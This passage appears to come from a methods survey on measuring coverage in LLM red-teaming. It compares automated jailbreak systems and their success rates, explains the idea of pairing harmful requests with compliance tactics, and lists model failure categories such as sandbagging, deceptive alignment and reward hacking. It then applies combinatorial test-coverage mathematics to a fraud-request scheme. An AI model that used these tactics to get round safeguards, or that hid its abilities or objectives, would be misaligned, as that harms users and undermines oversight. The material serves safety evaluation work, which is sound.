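*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the values, whereas ASTRAL's designers fixed them in advance. Given a broad risk such as hate speech, the model identifies components, such as coded language or the targeting of particular groups. It then lists settings where these might appear, like news commentary or academic writing, and the harm it expects. Another module writes prompts that vary the people targeted, the technical approach and the situation.

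This resembles the analysis step of facet analysis more than anything in the other methods. It could suggest aspects that a human team had overlooked. But the model breaks each risk down into a new set of aspects, so there is no fixed set of cells to use as the denominator for a coverage figure.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on all 314 categories at the most specific level of the AIR taxonomy, a published list of AI risks. Its attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B 90 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. This shows that the system is good at finding failures within a category, but it isn't evidence of broader coverage, because both sets of prompts cover the same categories and AIR-Bench's prompts can't adapt to the model.

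AutoRedTeamer also replaces prompts that keep failing, using successful ones as a guide. This makes sense for finding weaknesses but is a drawback for measuring coverage, because the final set of prompts will favour whatever the model handled badly, and requests it reliably refused may disappear. A team that wanted a coverage figure would have to keep the discarded prompts.

To assess diversity, Zhou and colleagues took successful prompts from three randomly chosen groups of categories and plotted them by meaning. The prompts spread about as widely as human-curated ones and more widely than those from an older automated method. Like clustering by meaning, such a plot can reveal repetition but not which combinations are missing.

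They also tested the system on 240 fixed requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It succeeded on 82 percent against Llama-3.1-70B and 28 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No rival exceeded 14 percent against Claude. In the same comparison, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18 percent against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with the 92 percent that Samvelyan and colleagues reported for smaller Llama models. The target models differed, and so did the task. HarmBench specifies exactly what harmful answer the attacker must obtain, whereas Rainbow Teaming normally writes its own requests. It is much easier to fill a cell labelled "cybercrime" with any successful request than to obtain one particular answer about cybercrime.

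*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 tactics for getting a model to comply, all collected from the internet by an earlier project. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million combinations, and adding a second tactic gives over 8 trillion, which is too many to test. In each trial, a small neural network trained on earlier results scores 500 random combinations, and an attacking model turns the chosen one into a prompt.

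Each experiment had 10,000 trials, enough to reach at most 0.0015 percent of the combinations of one request and one tactic. That figure would mean very little, because many of the requests closely resemble one another. Zymet and colleagues instead count how many different requests and tactics appear among the successes and measure how similar the successful attacks are. They ran the network in a cautious setting, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which favours what has already worked. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

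| How the program chose combinations | Successes in 10,000 trials | Different requests among them | Successes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 1.0 |
| Cautious learning | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1.2 |
| Aggressive learning | 4,500 | 1,052 | 4.3 |

The aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one but found fewer distinct requests that worked. This is a milder version of the difference between Team A, which reworded ten ideas, and Team B, which tried 150. The random method was the least effective, but its choices didn't depend on earlier successes, so its failures are easier to interpret. When a learning program never tries a combination, it may just be because its early results led it to try others.

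Successful attacks in the aggressive setting still used 2,933 different tactics. Zymet and colleagues suggest that the models they tested have defences against certain kinds of request but not against certain kinds of tactic. Keeping requests and tactics separate was useful here, because a single list of attacks would have mixed them together.

On HarmBench, the method succeeded on 93 percent of requests against Llama-3-70B and all requests against Mistral 7B. It had up to 150 attempts at each request, so these figures describe what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often a typical attempt works.

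### Counting failures or counting rules

The Coverage Score in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* counts a category only if at least one reply scores above a threshold for that kind of failure. The six categories are reward hacking (satisfying a metric without doing the task), deceptive alignment (concealing objectives), data exfiltration, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), inappropriate tool use and manipulation of the model's visible reasoning. They form a single list, so the scheme has only one dimension.

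The framework searches for failures while requiring varied prompts and a minimum Coverage Score. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 47 validated vulnerabilities across all six categories. Human experts with the same number of queries found 12, across five categories. Without the coverage requirement, the framework found slightly fewer vulnerabilities (44), and in only two of the six categories.

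The Coverage Score was much less useful for comparing methods, because three methods with very different results tied at 100 percent. Template-based attacks found 18 vulnerabilities and AdvPrompter, a competing automated method, found 23, but both also reached all six categories. Like *AutoPI*'s measure, the score also falls when a model is better defended. Each reply is scored in all six categories, so one reply could in principle count toward several.

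In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) count written rules instead. Their system, POLARIS, starts with 16 usage policies from nine AI companies and the explicit prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model splits these into single prohibitions, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules. It then identifies the entities and actions in each rule and writes the rule in formal logic.

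The system joins the entities and actions into a graph, merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and adds plausible links that the policies leave unstated. It then follows random paths through the graph to create scenarios, some of which combine several rules, and another model turns each scenario into a question. Like the schemes that record roles, the graph shows which entity performs which action. Its basic terms also have literary warrant, since they come from policy documents.

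POLARIS generated at least one question for every rule, which gives a "policy clause coverage" of 100 percent. A clause counts as covered whether or not a model fails. The figure measures coverage of the list of rules, not of the combinations in the graph, so a general rule against fraud would need only one question. In one check, 92.9 percent of the questions matched the prohibition they were meant to test, compared with 88.9 percent when a model worked directly from the policy text.

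Lu and colleagues also measured how much of ten existing prompt sets their questions covered. They counted a prompt as covered if one of their questions was close enough to it in meaning, and they tried three thresholds for "close enough". POLARIS covered 9 percent of SOS-Bench, a benchmark about scientific knowledge, at the strictest threshold, 54 percent at the middle one and 95 percent at the loosest. A coverage figure of this kind should therefore be reported with its distance threshold. Other researchers look for combinations inside the model, as *RACC* does by counting pairs of concepts that become active together.

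The POLARIS run produced 28,660 questions in under five hours for about $70. According to one judge, these led to 13,722 violations in Mistral 7B, compared with 157 for HarmBench. The comparison is uneven because HarmBench has only about 400 requests. On Llama 2, one of the other five targets, the larger SOS-Bench led to more violations than POLARIS (1,034 against 832).

The policies limit how completely the system covers harms. A harm that none of the twenty documents mentions may enter through the added links, but no clause requires a test for it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the quality of the policies and tests only single questions.

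### How the lists compare with the rules of division

Most of these methods have one dimension for the kind of harm and at least one for how the tester asks. They seldom divide the harm further by who does it, to whom or by what means. All 3,840 cells of the fraud scheme would fall under one value in Rainbow Teaming's grid, "fraud and scams", which ten prompts would cover. Wording, which the fraud scheme leaves out, made a large difference in ASTRAL's results, so a team could test each fraud cell in several styles, or in a different style each time if it can't test them all.

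Dimensions are easiest to work with when they are independent, as in Adaptive Instruction Composition, which can combine any request with any tactic. STAR's demographic groups apply to only two of its rules. This is reasonable, but it means a team can't calculate the number of cells by multiplying the lengths of all the lists. HARM has a separate version of each way of asking for each risk category, so "role play" may mean slightly different things in different categories.

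Overlap between categories is a bigger weakness. Rainbow Teaming lists "criminal planning" and "fraud and scams" as separate risks, but planning a fraud fits both. ASTRAL's writing styles mix vocabulary (slang), sentence form (a question) and framing (role-play), and its list of persuasion techniques has separate entries for citing an expert and citing an authority. A question in slang about laundering a drug gang's money would fit two of its styles and three of its categories (drugs, financial crime and organised crime), so six nearly identical prompts could fill six cells. In the six-category framework, a model that hides its abilities to avoid scrutiny seems to fit both sandbagging and deceptive alignment.

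ASTRAL is also not exhaustive, because none of its 420 cells covers a request made without persuasion. HARM includes such requests by making "direct" one of its six ways of asking. Rainbow Teaming and ASTRAL both assume that the user wants something harmful. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) instead starts from users with innocent or ambiguous intentions and looks for situations in which an AI agent's use of tools still leads to harm. Microsoft's ontology also includes such users.

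The table compares the eight methods. Their results come from different models, judges and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the models are also small or several years old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

| Method | Dimensions | What counts as covered | Models tested | Main result | Main problem with the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues | 10 risks × 10 attack styles | A cell with a stored prompt | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna | Attacks worked in 92–98% of cells | Risks overlap |
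| STAR, Weidinger and colleagues | Rule, adversariality, use, topic, demographic group | No single figure; compares spread | One proprietary model | Race and gender mattered in combination | Testers choose topics freely |
| HARM, Zhang and colleagues | 2,255 descriptors × 6 ways of asking | No single figure; samples descriptors evenly | Six open models | Safety scores of 57 to 87 | Mostly a tree, with values from GPT-4 |
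| ASTRAL, Ugarte and colleagues | 14 categories × 6 styles × 5 persuasion techniques | A cell with a test | Seven, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 | Nearly twice the failures of an existing dataset | Styles overlap; no "no persuasion" value |
| AutoRedTeamer, Zhou and colleagues | Components, settings and targets chosen for each risk | No single figure; plots prompts by meaning | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% success on Llama-3-8B, against 21% for AIR-Bench | No fixed values |
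| Adaptive Instruction Composition, Zymet and colleagues | 50,500 requests × 13,311 tactics | No share; counts different requests and tactics that succeed | Mistral 7B and two Llama models | 4,500 successes in 10,000 trials, against 876 at random | Many values nearly repeat others |
| *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* | 6 threat categories | A category with a detected failure | Mainly GPT-OSS-20B | 47 vulnerabilities, against 12 for human experts | One dimension, with overlapping values |
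| POLARIS, Lu and colleagues | Entities and actions from written rules | A rule with at least one question | Six small open models | 100% of rules covered | Counts rules, not combinations |

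## How is the coverage of a facet scheme calculated?

Scheme coverage is the share of valid combinations tested, and it depends heavily on how many facets each combination includes. A team can count single values (has any test used a call?), pairs (has any test combined a call with a victim over 65?), larger groups, or complete cells. Software testers write *t* for the number of facets in each combination. *T-way coverage* is the share of valid combinations of values from any *t* facets that appear in at least one test. Single-value coverage is 1-way coverage, and full-cell coverage in a six-facet scheme is 6-way coverage.

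### Four tests and 24 pairs

Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, explain the idea with four variables that can each be 0 or 1, and four tests:

| Variable | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four variables, and each choice allows four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11), which makes 24 pairs. The tests include 19 of them, or 79 percent. One of the five missing pairs is a = 1 with b = 1, so if the software crashes whenever both are 1, these tests won't reveal it.

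The same four tests give very different figures at other sizes:

| What is counted | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Pairs | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| Triples | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Complete cells | 4 of 16 | 25% |

"Pair coverage" can also refer to a stricter measure that Kuhn and colleagues define, the share of variable pairs for which *every* pair of values appears. Only b with d and c with d qualify, so coverage is 2 of 6, or 33 percent. They also report the least-covered pair of variables, here b with c at 50 percent, which indicates where to add tests.

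Researchers developed these measures for spacecraft software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes a system with 82 variables, most of them binary, for which engineers had written 7,489 tests without a coverage target. For 82 percent of the variable pairs, the tests included every pair of values, and for about 98 percent they included at least three-quarters of the pairs of values. The system has roughly 2 × 10^25 complete cells, so its full-cell coverage was practically zero and would have remained so even with a million more tests.

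Coverage usually falls quickly as *t* rises. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) cites an analysis of tests that engineers at the train maker Bombardier wrote by hand. On average, the tests covered 78.6 percent of pairs, 57 percent of triples and 13 percent of 6-way combinations.

### The fraud scheme in numbers

The six facets of the fraud scheme have 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4 values, or 24 in total. To count the pairs of values, the team multiplies the sizes of every two facets and adds the results. Offender and target give 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, offender and stage give 3 × 5 = 15, and the total over all fifteen combinations of two facets is 239. The same method with three facets at a time gives 1,264 triples. Multiplying the sizes of all six facets gives 3,840 cells.

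Each request has one value from each facet, so it covers 15 pairs and 20 triples of values but only one cell, and a small number of requests can therefore cover all the pairs. The minimum depends on the two largest facets. Stage has five values and the next largest facets have four each, so Stage forms 20 pairs with any one of them. A request can contain only one of those 20, so covering all pairs takes at least 20 requests. Covering all triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80.

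A set of tests that includes every combination of values from any *t* facets is a *covering array*. For the fraud scheme, 25 requests are enough to cover every pair, and the team can construct them by hand:

1. Number the values in each facet from 0.
2. Choose two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 4. There are 25 ways to do this, and each produces one request.
3. Give the six facets the numbers y, x, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and x + 4y, subtracting 5 until each is below 5.
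4. Where a facet has no value with that number, use any value it does have.

Any two of the six numbers determine x and y, so for any two positions, every pair of numbers occurs in exactly one request. With x = 1 and y = 2, the numbers are 2, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4. In the scheme's order of values, the first five describe an organised operation that targets someone aged 18 to 39, asks them to help a person or cause, writes privately, and is at the persuasion stage. The "help requested" facet has no value for the last number, so the team might choose "content", which gives a message for a romance scam.

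A similar construction with three starting numbers covers every triple in 125 requests. The table compares these arrays with two simpler plans that Kuhn and colleagues discuss. One plan uses every value at least once, and the other starts from one typical request and changes a single value at a time.

| Plan | Requests | Pairs covered | Triples covered | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value once | 5 | At most 31% | At most 8% | 0.1% |
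| One change at a time | 19 | 44% | 16% | 0.5% |
| Covering array for pairs | 25 | 100% | At most 40% | At most 0.7% |
| Covering array for triples | 125 | 100% | 100% | At most 3.3% |
| Every cell | 3,840 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A team could correctly report the same 125 requests as 100 percent coverage or as 3 percent, depending on the value of *t*, so a coverage figure given without *t* is close to meaningless.

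A team can also cover most of the pairs without careful design. If it picked 25 cells at random, it would cover about 79 percent of the pairs on average. The covering array guarantees all of them, but a team with a few hundred varied requests has probably covered most pairs already. It can label those requests, list the missing pairs and write new requests only for those.

### Why software testers settle for small combinations

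Testers accept a low *t* because most known software faults require only a few conditions at once. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. That fault requires two conditions, so testing every pair of conditions would find it.

They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software:

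| Software | What triggered the failures |
|---|---|
| Medical devices, 109 recalls | Testing all pairs would have found 97%; the most complex needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered over 70%; none needed more than six |
| Planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 | Pairs found over 80% of some types of bug, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs |
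| Functions in 15 commercial operating systems | Single values triggered over 80% of the errors detected |

No failure in these systems needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. If every failure involves *t* or fewer factors, testing all *t*-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Twenty inputs with ten values each have 10^20 complete combinations, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every four-way combination.

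There is also evidence that test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test sets on eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of value combinations a test set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

However, the rule is an observation about particular programs, and the evidence has gaps. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Such data are also less likely to include a clear cause for faults that nobody could reproduce, and these may be the complicated ones. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff suggest in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* that hard-to-reproduce bugs involve more interacting factors than simple bugs do.

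### Do language models follow the same pattern?

A likely reason for the pattern is that programmers write rules that check one or two conditions at a time, such as "if the altitude is zero and the speed is above 100". A language model computes its reply from the whole text of the request rather than from a list of such rules, so a failure could depend on five or six features at once.

Two other differences weaken the case for a low *t*. Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so a passing test clears every combination in it. A chat model often picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. A facet value is also much less precise than a software setting, since "private written message" could be any of countless texts. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their argument to software whose variables take a few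 discrete values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Conversations with a chat model don't meet either condition.

The closest measurement of whether AI models break the pattern used questions about photographs, not harmful requests. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) distorted photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and altered the questions about them in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so every question had 20 × 20 = 400 combined versions. They ran all 400 versions of 1,500 questions on four models, so they could check exactly what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

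Wan and Wang tested models on questions about photographs, changing both the photograph and the wording. They treated the type and strength of each change as four facets and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values from different facets. They then selected the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and after every change to the photograph or the wording alone. The two Qwen models they tested failed at least one combined version of 29 and 26 percent of these questions, even though they failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests.

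On average, these arrays found 53 percent of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57 percent for the other. They would have found all of them if pairs of values triggered every failure. Choosing 25 versions at random would have found 43 to 44 percent, and starting with the strongest distortions found 65 to 68 percent.

These results are a reason not to apply the 97 percent figure for medical devices to AI models, but the comparison puts pairwise testing at a disadvantage. Wan and Wang had already removed every question that failed after a single change, which excluded the easiest failures to find. They also generated each strength of each change separately, so a typing error in a particular word might exist at only one strength. If that error caused a failure only with one version of the photograph, the failure would involve all four facets because of how the changes were generated.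 The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Wan and Wang found about 80 percent of the affected questions with 25 tests when they ordered the tests by how often each combination had made other models fail. A red team could similarly start with cells where earlier models failed, but it should record these tests separately because they no longer represent the scheme evenly.

Experiments on prompts also show that effects don't simply add up. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems with every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. Adding the separate effects of the JSON data format, an expert persona and moderate urgency predicted that GPT-4o-mini would solve 85.4 percent of the problems, but it solved 73.2 percent. This model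 did worse than predicted under all eight combinations of three constraints, while the two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent loss.

Jadhav and colleagues call the gap a three-way interaction, but they subtract only the effects of single constraints, so the gap also includes any effect of two constraints together. The result therefore doesn't establish that triples matter, and a covering array for pairs might have revealed much of the problem.

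Some evidence favours testing small combinations of values. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses 60,112 safety results from different models, benchmarks and scaffolds (the software around a model that organises how it works on a task). The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 3.2 times as much of the variation in results as the scaffold alone, so testing scaffolds separately would have been misleading. Adding a three-way interaction explained only about 0.8 percentage points more of the variation, so testing pairs would have captured most of the pattern. But explained variation is a poor guide to rare failures, because a combination of three values that makes a model help with a serious fraud might occur in so few tests that it barely changes the total.

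A red team can check whether covering pairs is enough for its own model by running the 25 requests that cover all pairs and then the 125 that cover all triples. If the larger set reveals new failures that depend on three values together, pairs were not enough for that model and domain. The team should repeat the requests before drawing that conclusion, because a new failure could also be due to chance or different wording.

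### Combinations that can't occur

The denominator should include only valid combinations, so the team has to find the impossible ones. Morphological analysis, the technique Onwubiko used to look for new types of fraud, is faster than checking all 3,840 cells individually. The analyst compares each value with every value in the other facets, decides whether the two could ever occur together, and deletes every cell that contains an impossible pair. For the fraud scheme, this takes 239 judgements. If the model can't produce speech, for example, the team can rule out the pair "call" and "direct action", which removes 240 cells at once.

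Checking values in pairs misses combinations that are impossible only when three values are combined. The fraud scheme excludes 144 cells because a chat model can't take direct action in person during first contact, persuasion or handover. But "in person" is compatible with "direct action" during preparation, and with "handover" when a human fraudster collects the money. "Direct action" and "handover" are compatible by email. Every pair passes the check, so the 144 cells would stay in. The team needs to add a separate rule that covers the three facets together.

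This exclusion leaves the number of pairs at 239 but reduces the triples from 1,264 to 1,261 and the cells from 3,840 to 3,696. Qin and colleagues give a similar example from software, in which one rule about an operating system, a browser and a network reduces 36 possible tests to 34 without removing any pairs.

Exclusions can also make up to three requests in the 125-request covering array impossible if the team assigns the spare numbers to other values. Deleting those requests would also remove the valid triples they contain. The team can instead replace each with three requests, one that changes only the channel, one only the stage and one only the help requested, so 131 requests are enough to cover every valid triple.

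Treating every combination missing from the records as impossible is a shortcut to avoid. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker accept this assumption for very large datasets in which physical limits rule out many combinations. Their counterexample is a small driving simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine, which a car will eventually encounter. Fraud records are more like this simulation than those very large datasets, so a combination missing from them may still be possible.

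### Wrong labels

A coverage figure also depends on testers putting each request in the right cell. If they label each of the six facets correctly 95 percent of the time, and mistakes in different facets are independent, all six labels will be right for only 74 percent of requests (0.95^6). Any given pair of labels will be right for 90 percent of requests and any triple for 86 percent, so label errors affect full-cell coverage more than pair or triple coverage.

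Labeling errors are a bigger problem for an efficient set of tests than for one with many duplicates. A covering array has few duplicates, so if someone mislabels a request, there may be no other request that covers the same pairs. The 25-request array contains 375 pair entries (25 × 15). If each label is 95 percent accurate, about 37 of these entries would be wrong, because an error in either label makes the pair wrong. Some of the affected pairs would appear correctly elsewhere, but the team could no longer claim that it had covered all 239 pairs.

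The remedy for mislabeled requests is to have a second person label a sample and to report the error rate beside the coverage. If a team wrote one request for each cell and only 93 percent matched their cells, about the rate for POLARIS's questions, the actual coverage would be about 93 percent, not 100 percent.

Mistakes in judging the *reply* don't affect coverage, but they do affect the failures a team reports alongside it. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 recorded failures by hand and confirmed 57 (80 percent) after resolving disputes about synonyms, reference answers and format.

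### Harms that matter more than others

Ordinary coverage weights every cell equally, so an untested request for a harmless-looking fact counts as much as an untested request to take a pensioner's savings. A weighted measure scores each cell by severity, then divides the total score of the tested cells by the total score of all valid cells.

Suppose, for simplicity, that no cells are impossible and that a team tests every cell except those in the handover stage. Its ordinary coverage is four-fifths, or 80 percent. If it decides that handover cells matter three times as much as the others, its weighted coverage is 4 ÷ (4 + 3), or 57 percent. With a weight of ten, it is 29 percent. The tests are the same in each case, so the weighted figure depends heavily on a judgement that may have little evidence to support it. A team should choose its weights before testing and also publish the unweighted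 figure.

It may be easier to use severity to decide where to test larger combinations. The team could cover every valid triple of channel, stage and help requested, and only pairs for the other facets. This needs at least 4 × 5 × 4 − 3 = 77 requests, one for each valid triple, compared with at least 80 to cover all triples in the scheme. The difference is small here because these are among the largest facets. In a scheme with 15 facets, covering all triples would take many more requests than covering those in one important group.

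### How often to test each cell

Coverage counts a cell as covered after one attempt, but a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse next time. Suppose a team makes 20 independent attempts in a cell and none produces a harmful answer. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^20, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. The team can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent.

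The table gives the limit for other numbers of attempts, and the total number needed for different levels of coverage.

| Attempts per request, with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Total for 25 requests (all pairs) | Total for 131 requests (all valid triples) | Total for 3,696 requests (all valid cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25 | 131 | 3,696 |
| 3 | 63% | 75 | 393 | 11,088 |
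| 20 | 14% | 500 | 2,620 | 73,920 |
| 59 | 5% | 1,475 | 7,729 | 218,064 |
| 299 | 1% | 7,475 | 39,169 | 1,105,104 |

With three prompts per cell, as in ASTRAL, a cell with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 63 percent. Similarly, *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, examines cutting its main grid from 2,160 prompts to 144, one per cell. The smaller set keeps full coverage and can detect one unusually large difference, but it is too small to compare models that differ by a few points.

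Low failure rates occur in safety tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models on ten safety scenarios, most with 240 responses per model. In a scenario about a former client's credentials, three models had measured failure rates of 0, 0.8 and 28.8 percent. Twenty attempts would almost certainly produce a failure in the third model. But if the second model's true rate is 0.8 percent, 20 attempts would have an 85 percent chance of producing no failures. For a product with millions of users, the difference between 0 and 0.8 percent could matter a lot.

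Sending 20 different requests from a cell gives information about the cell, whereas sending one request 20 times measures the failure rate only for that wording. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* applies this distinction when it compares overall results, treating its ten prompts as ten observations even though it has about 2,460 responses per model. A red team would usually learn more from 20 wordings than from 20 repeats, though it should repeat any wording that causes a failure to see how often the failure recurs.

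Repeating a test is least useful when a model always picks its most likely next word. Wan and Wang used this setting. When they reran the tests that the Qwen models had failed, the models failed about 90 percent of them again. The models failed fewer than 1 percent of the matched tests that they had passed the first time.

If the limit for each request has 95 percent confidence, the confidence that all the limits are right is lower. With 25 independent limits that each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 72 percent. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario when there are many. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of requests. With 25 requests, twenty attempts at each without a failure would then put the upper limit on each request's failure rate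 at about 27 percent instead of 14.

Combining results can partly make up for this. In the 25-request array, each stage appears in five requests, so 20 attempts at each request give 100 attempts per stage. If none fails, the *average* failure rate across those five requests is below about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. One of the five could still be much worse than the others, so the team should say whether a limit applies to a single cell or to a group.

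### Comparing two sets of tests

Researchers have adapted combinatorial coverage to machine learning, mainly to compare a model's training data with the data it receives in use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *set difference combinatorial coverage* for this purpose as the share of the *t*-way combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. The value is 0 if the other dataset contains all of these combinations and 1 if it contains none.

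Lanus and Freeman's *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* describes how the measure helped explain why a model trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the pairs found in the southern images than vice versa. In a separate study, adding a few images from the new setting to the training data improved accuracy more when researchers used set differences to choose the images than when they chose the same number at random.

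A red team could use the measure to compare its tests with reports of real misuse. Suppose its tests contain 200 of the fraud scheme's pairs and the reports contain 120, of which 90 are also in the tests. The difference is 30 ÷ 120, so the team has yet to test 25 percent of the reported pairs. In the opposite direction, 110 of the 200 tested pairs don't appear in the reports, which is a difference of 55 percent. This isn't a fault in the tests, because a red team is supposed to try things before criminals do.

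Comparing sets can also help locate the cause of a failure. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker look for combinations that appear in failing tests but not in passing ones. In ordinary software, a combination that appears in a passing test can't cause the failure by itself. With a chat model, the same combination may pass once and fail later, so the team has to look for combinations that are much more common in failing tests than in passing ones, which takes many more tests.

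The usefulness of these measures is less certain for AI than for ordinary software. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that it has depended heavily on the dataset. *TestifAI* (2026) criticises methods based on covering arrays for assuming that most failures come from combinations of a few conditions, and for aiming for coverage without modelling how the combined conditions change a model's behaviour.

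The choice of facets matters because, as Lanus and Freeman warn, coverage can be misleading if it counts unimportant features or omits important ones. They describe how to identify the important ones by training models without particular combinations and measuring what gets worse. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution and time of day affected both measures of accuracy, but the maximum camera angle affected neither. A red team can rarely retrain the model, but it can vary one facet while keeping the others fixed, and consider dropping that facet if the failure rate hardly changes in several settings.

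Basic coverage also counts a pair that appears in one test as much as a pair that appears in a thousand, although Lanus and Freeman point out that frequency affects what a model learns. When a red team compares its tests with misuse reports, it should therefore look at how often each pair occurs as well as which pairs are missing. It should also count the reports that fit no cell. These drop out of the comparison, so the difference can look like zero even when the scheme itself has a large gap.

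## How can a team estimate what its scheme has left out?

Nobody has a full list of the real harms in a domain, so a team can only estimate how complete its scheme is. It can check the scheme against incidents that weren't used to build it, which assumes that those incidents resemble the whole domain. It can use its rarest findings to estimate how many types of failure are still unseen, which assumes that testers find failures independently. It can also compare its tests with a measure that doesn't use the scheme, which helps only if that measure doesn't share the scheme's gaps.

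### Checking the scheme against held-out incidents

Before building the fraud scheme, a team could randomly set aside 200 incident reports and take the scheme's terms from the rest. When the scheme is finished, two people try to place each of the 200 reports in a cell. If 30 fit nowhere, scheme completeness is 85 percent by this test, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 89 percent. If all 200 fit, the true share of misfits could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

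Splitting one archive at random is a fairly weak test of what a scheme has left out, because both parts lack whatever the archive lacks. Even a large collection can have big gaps. Of the 507 entries in the attack taxonomy that Iyer and colleagues compiled, 106 were documented attack types that no paper in their collection mentioned. Reports from a later year or a different source, such as a victims' charity, provide a stronger test.

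Classifiers may also force reports into cells, as GPT-4 did when it never answered "Other". *OmicsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on bioinformatics research, deals with this by analysing failures in two ways. A judge model labels each failed attempt from a fixed list of 13 failure modes. Separately, software describes the attempts in words and groups similar descriptions before a model names the groups. A red team could group its held-out reports in the same way and look for groups that match no cell.

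A report can also fit a cell even when the scheme misses much of the harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates the severity of incidents in a public database. The taxonomy's ten original categories came from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the tracker added three more: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Suppose a chatbot's advice cost a user their savings and left them in despair. Under the original ten categories, a classifier could have recorded only the financial loss and still counted the incident as a fit. Classifiers should therefore note any harm the cell leaves out, as well as whether the report fits.

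The tracker rates one incident at a time, so it still misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. The same limit affects harm that emerges from many agents acting together, and adding a fourteenth category wouldn't fix it. The tracker also relies on voluntary reports, so its sample is biased.

### What a revision does to earlier coverage figures

Enlarging a scheme lowers its coverage figure, as the small fraud scheme with twelve combinations showed. The size of the drop depends on whether the team adds a value or a facet. If the held-out fraud reports include false payment codes stuck on parking meters, the team might decide to add a value, a fifth channel, for them. It could instead add the three-value facet for who is deceived, to include the AI shopping agent. The figures in the table apply if the old tests covered every cell and all involved deceiving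 the target directly, and if every combination is possible.

| Change | Pairs in the scheme | Pairs covered by old tests | Cells in the scheme | Cells covered by old tests | New requests needed to cover all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 100% | 3,840 | 100% | 0 |
| Fifth channel | 259 | 92% | 4,800 | 80% | 5 |
| Facet for who is deceived | 311 | 85% | 11,520 | 33% | 10 |

To restore pair coverage, the new channel has to appear with each of the 20 values in the other facets. Five requests can be enough because the largest of those facets has five values. Restoring full-cell coverage would take 960 requests for the new channel and 7,680 for the new facet.

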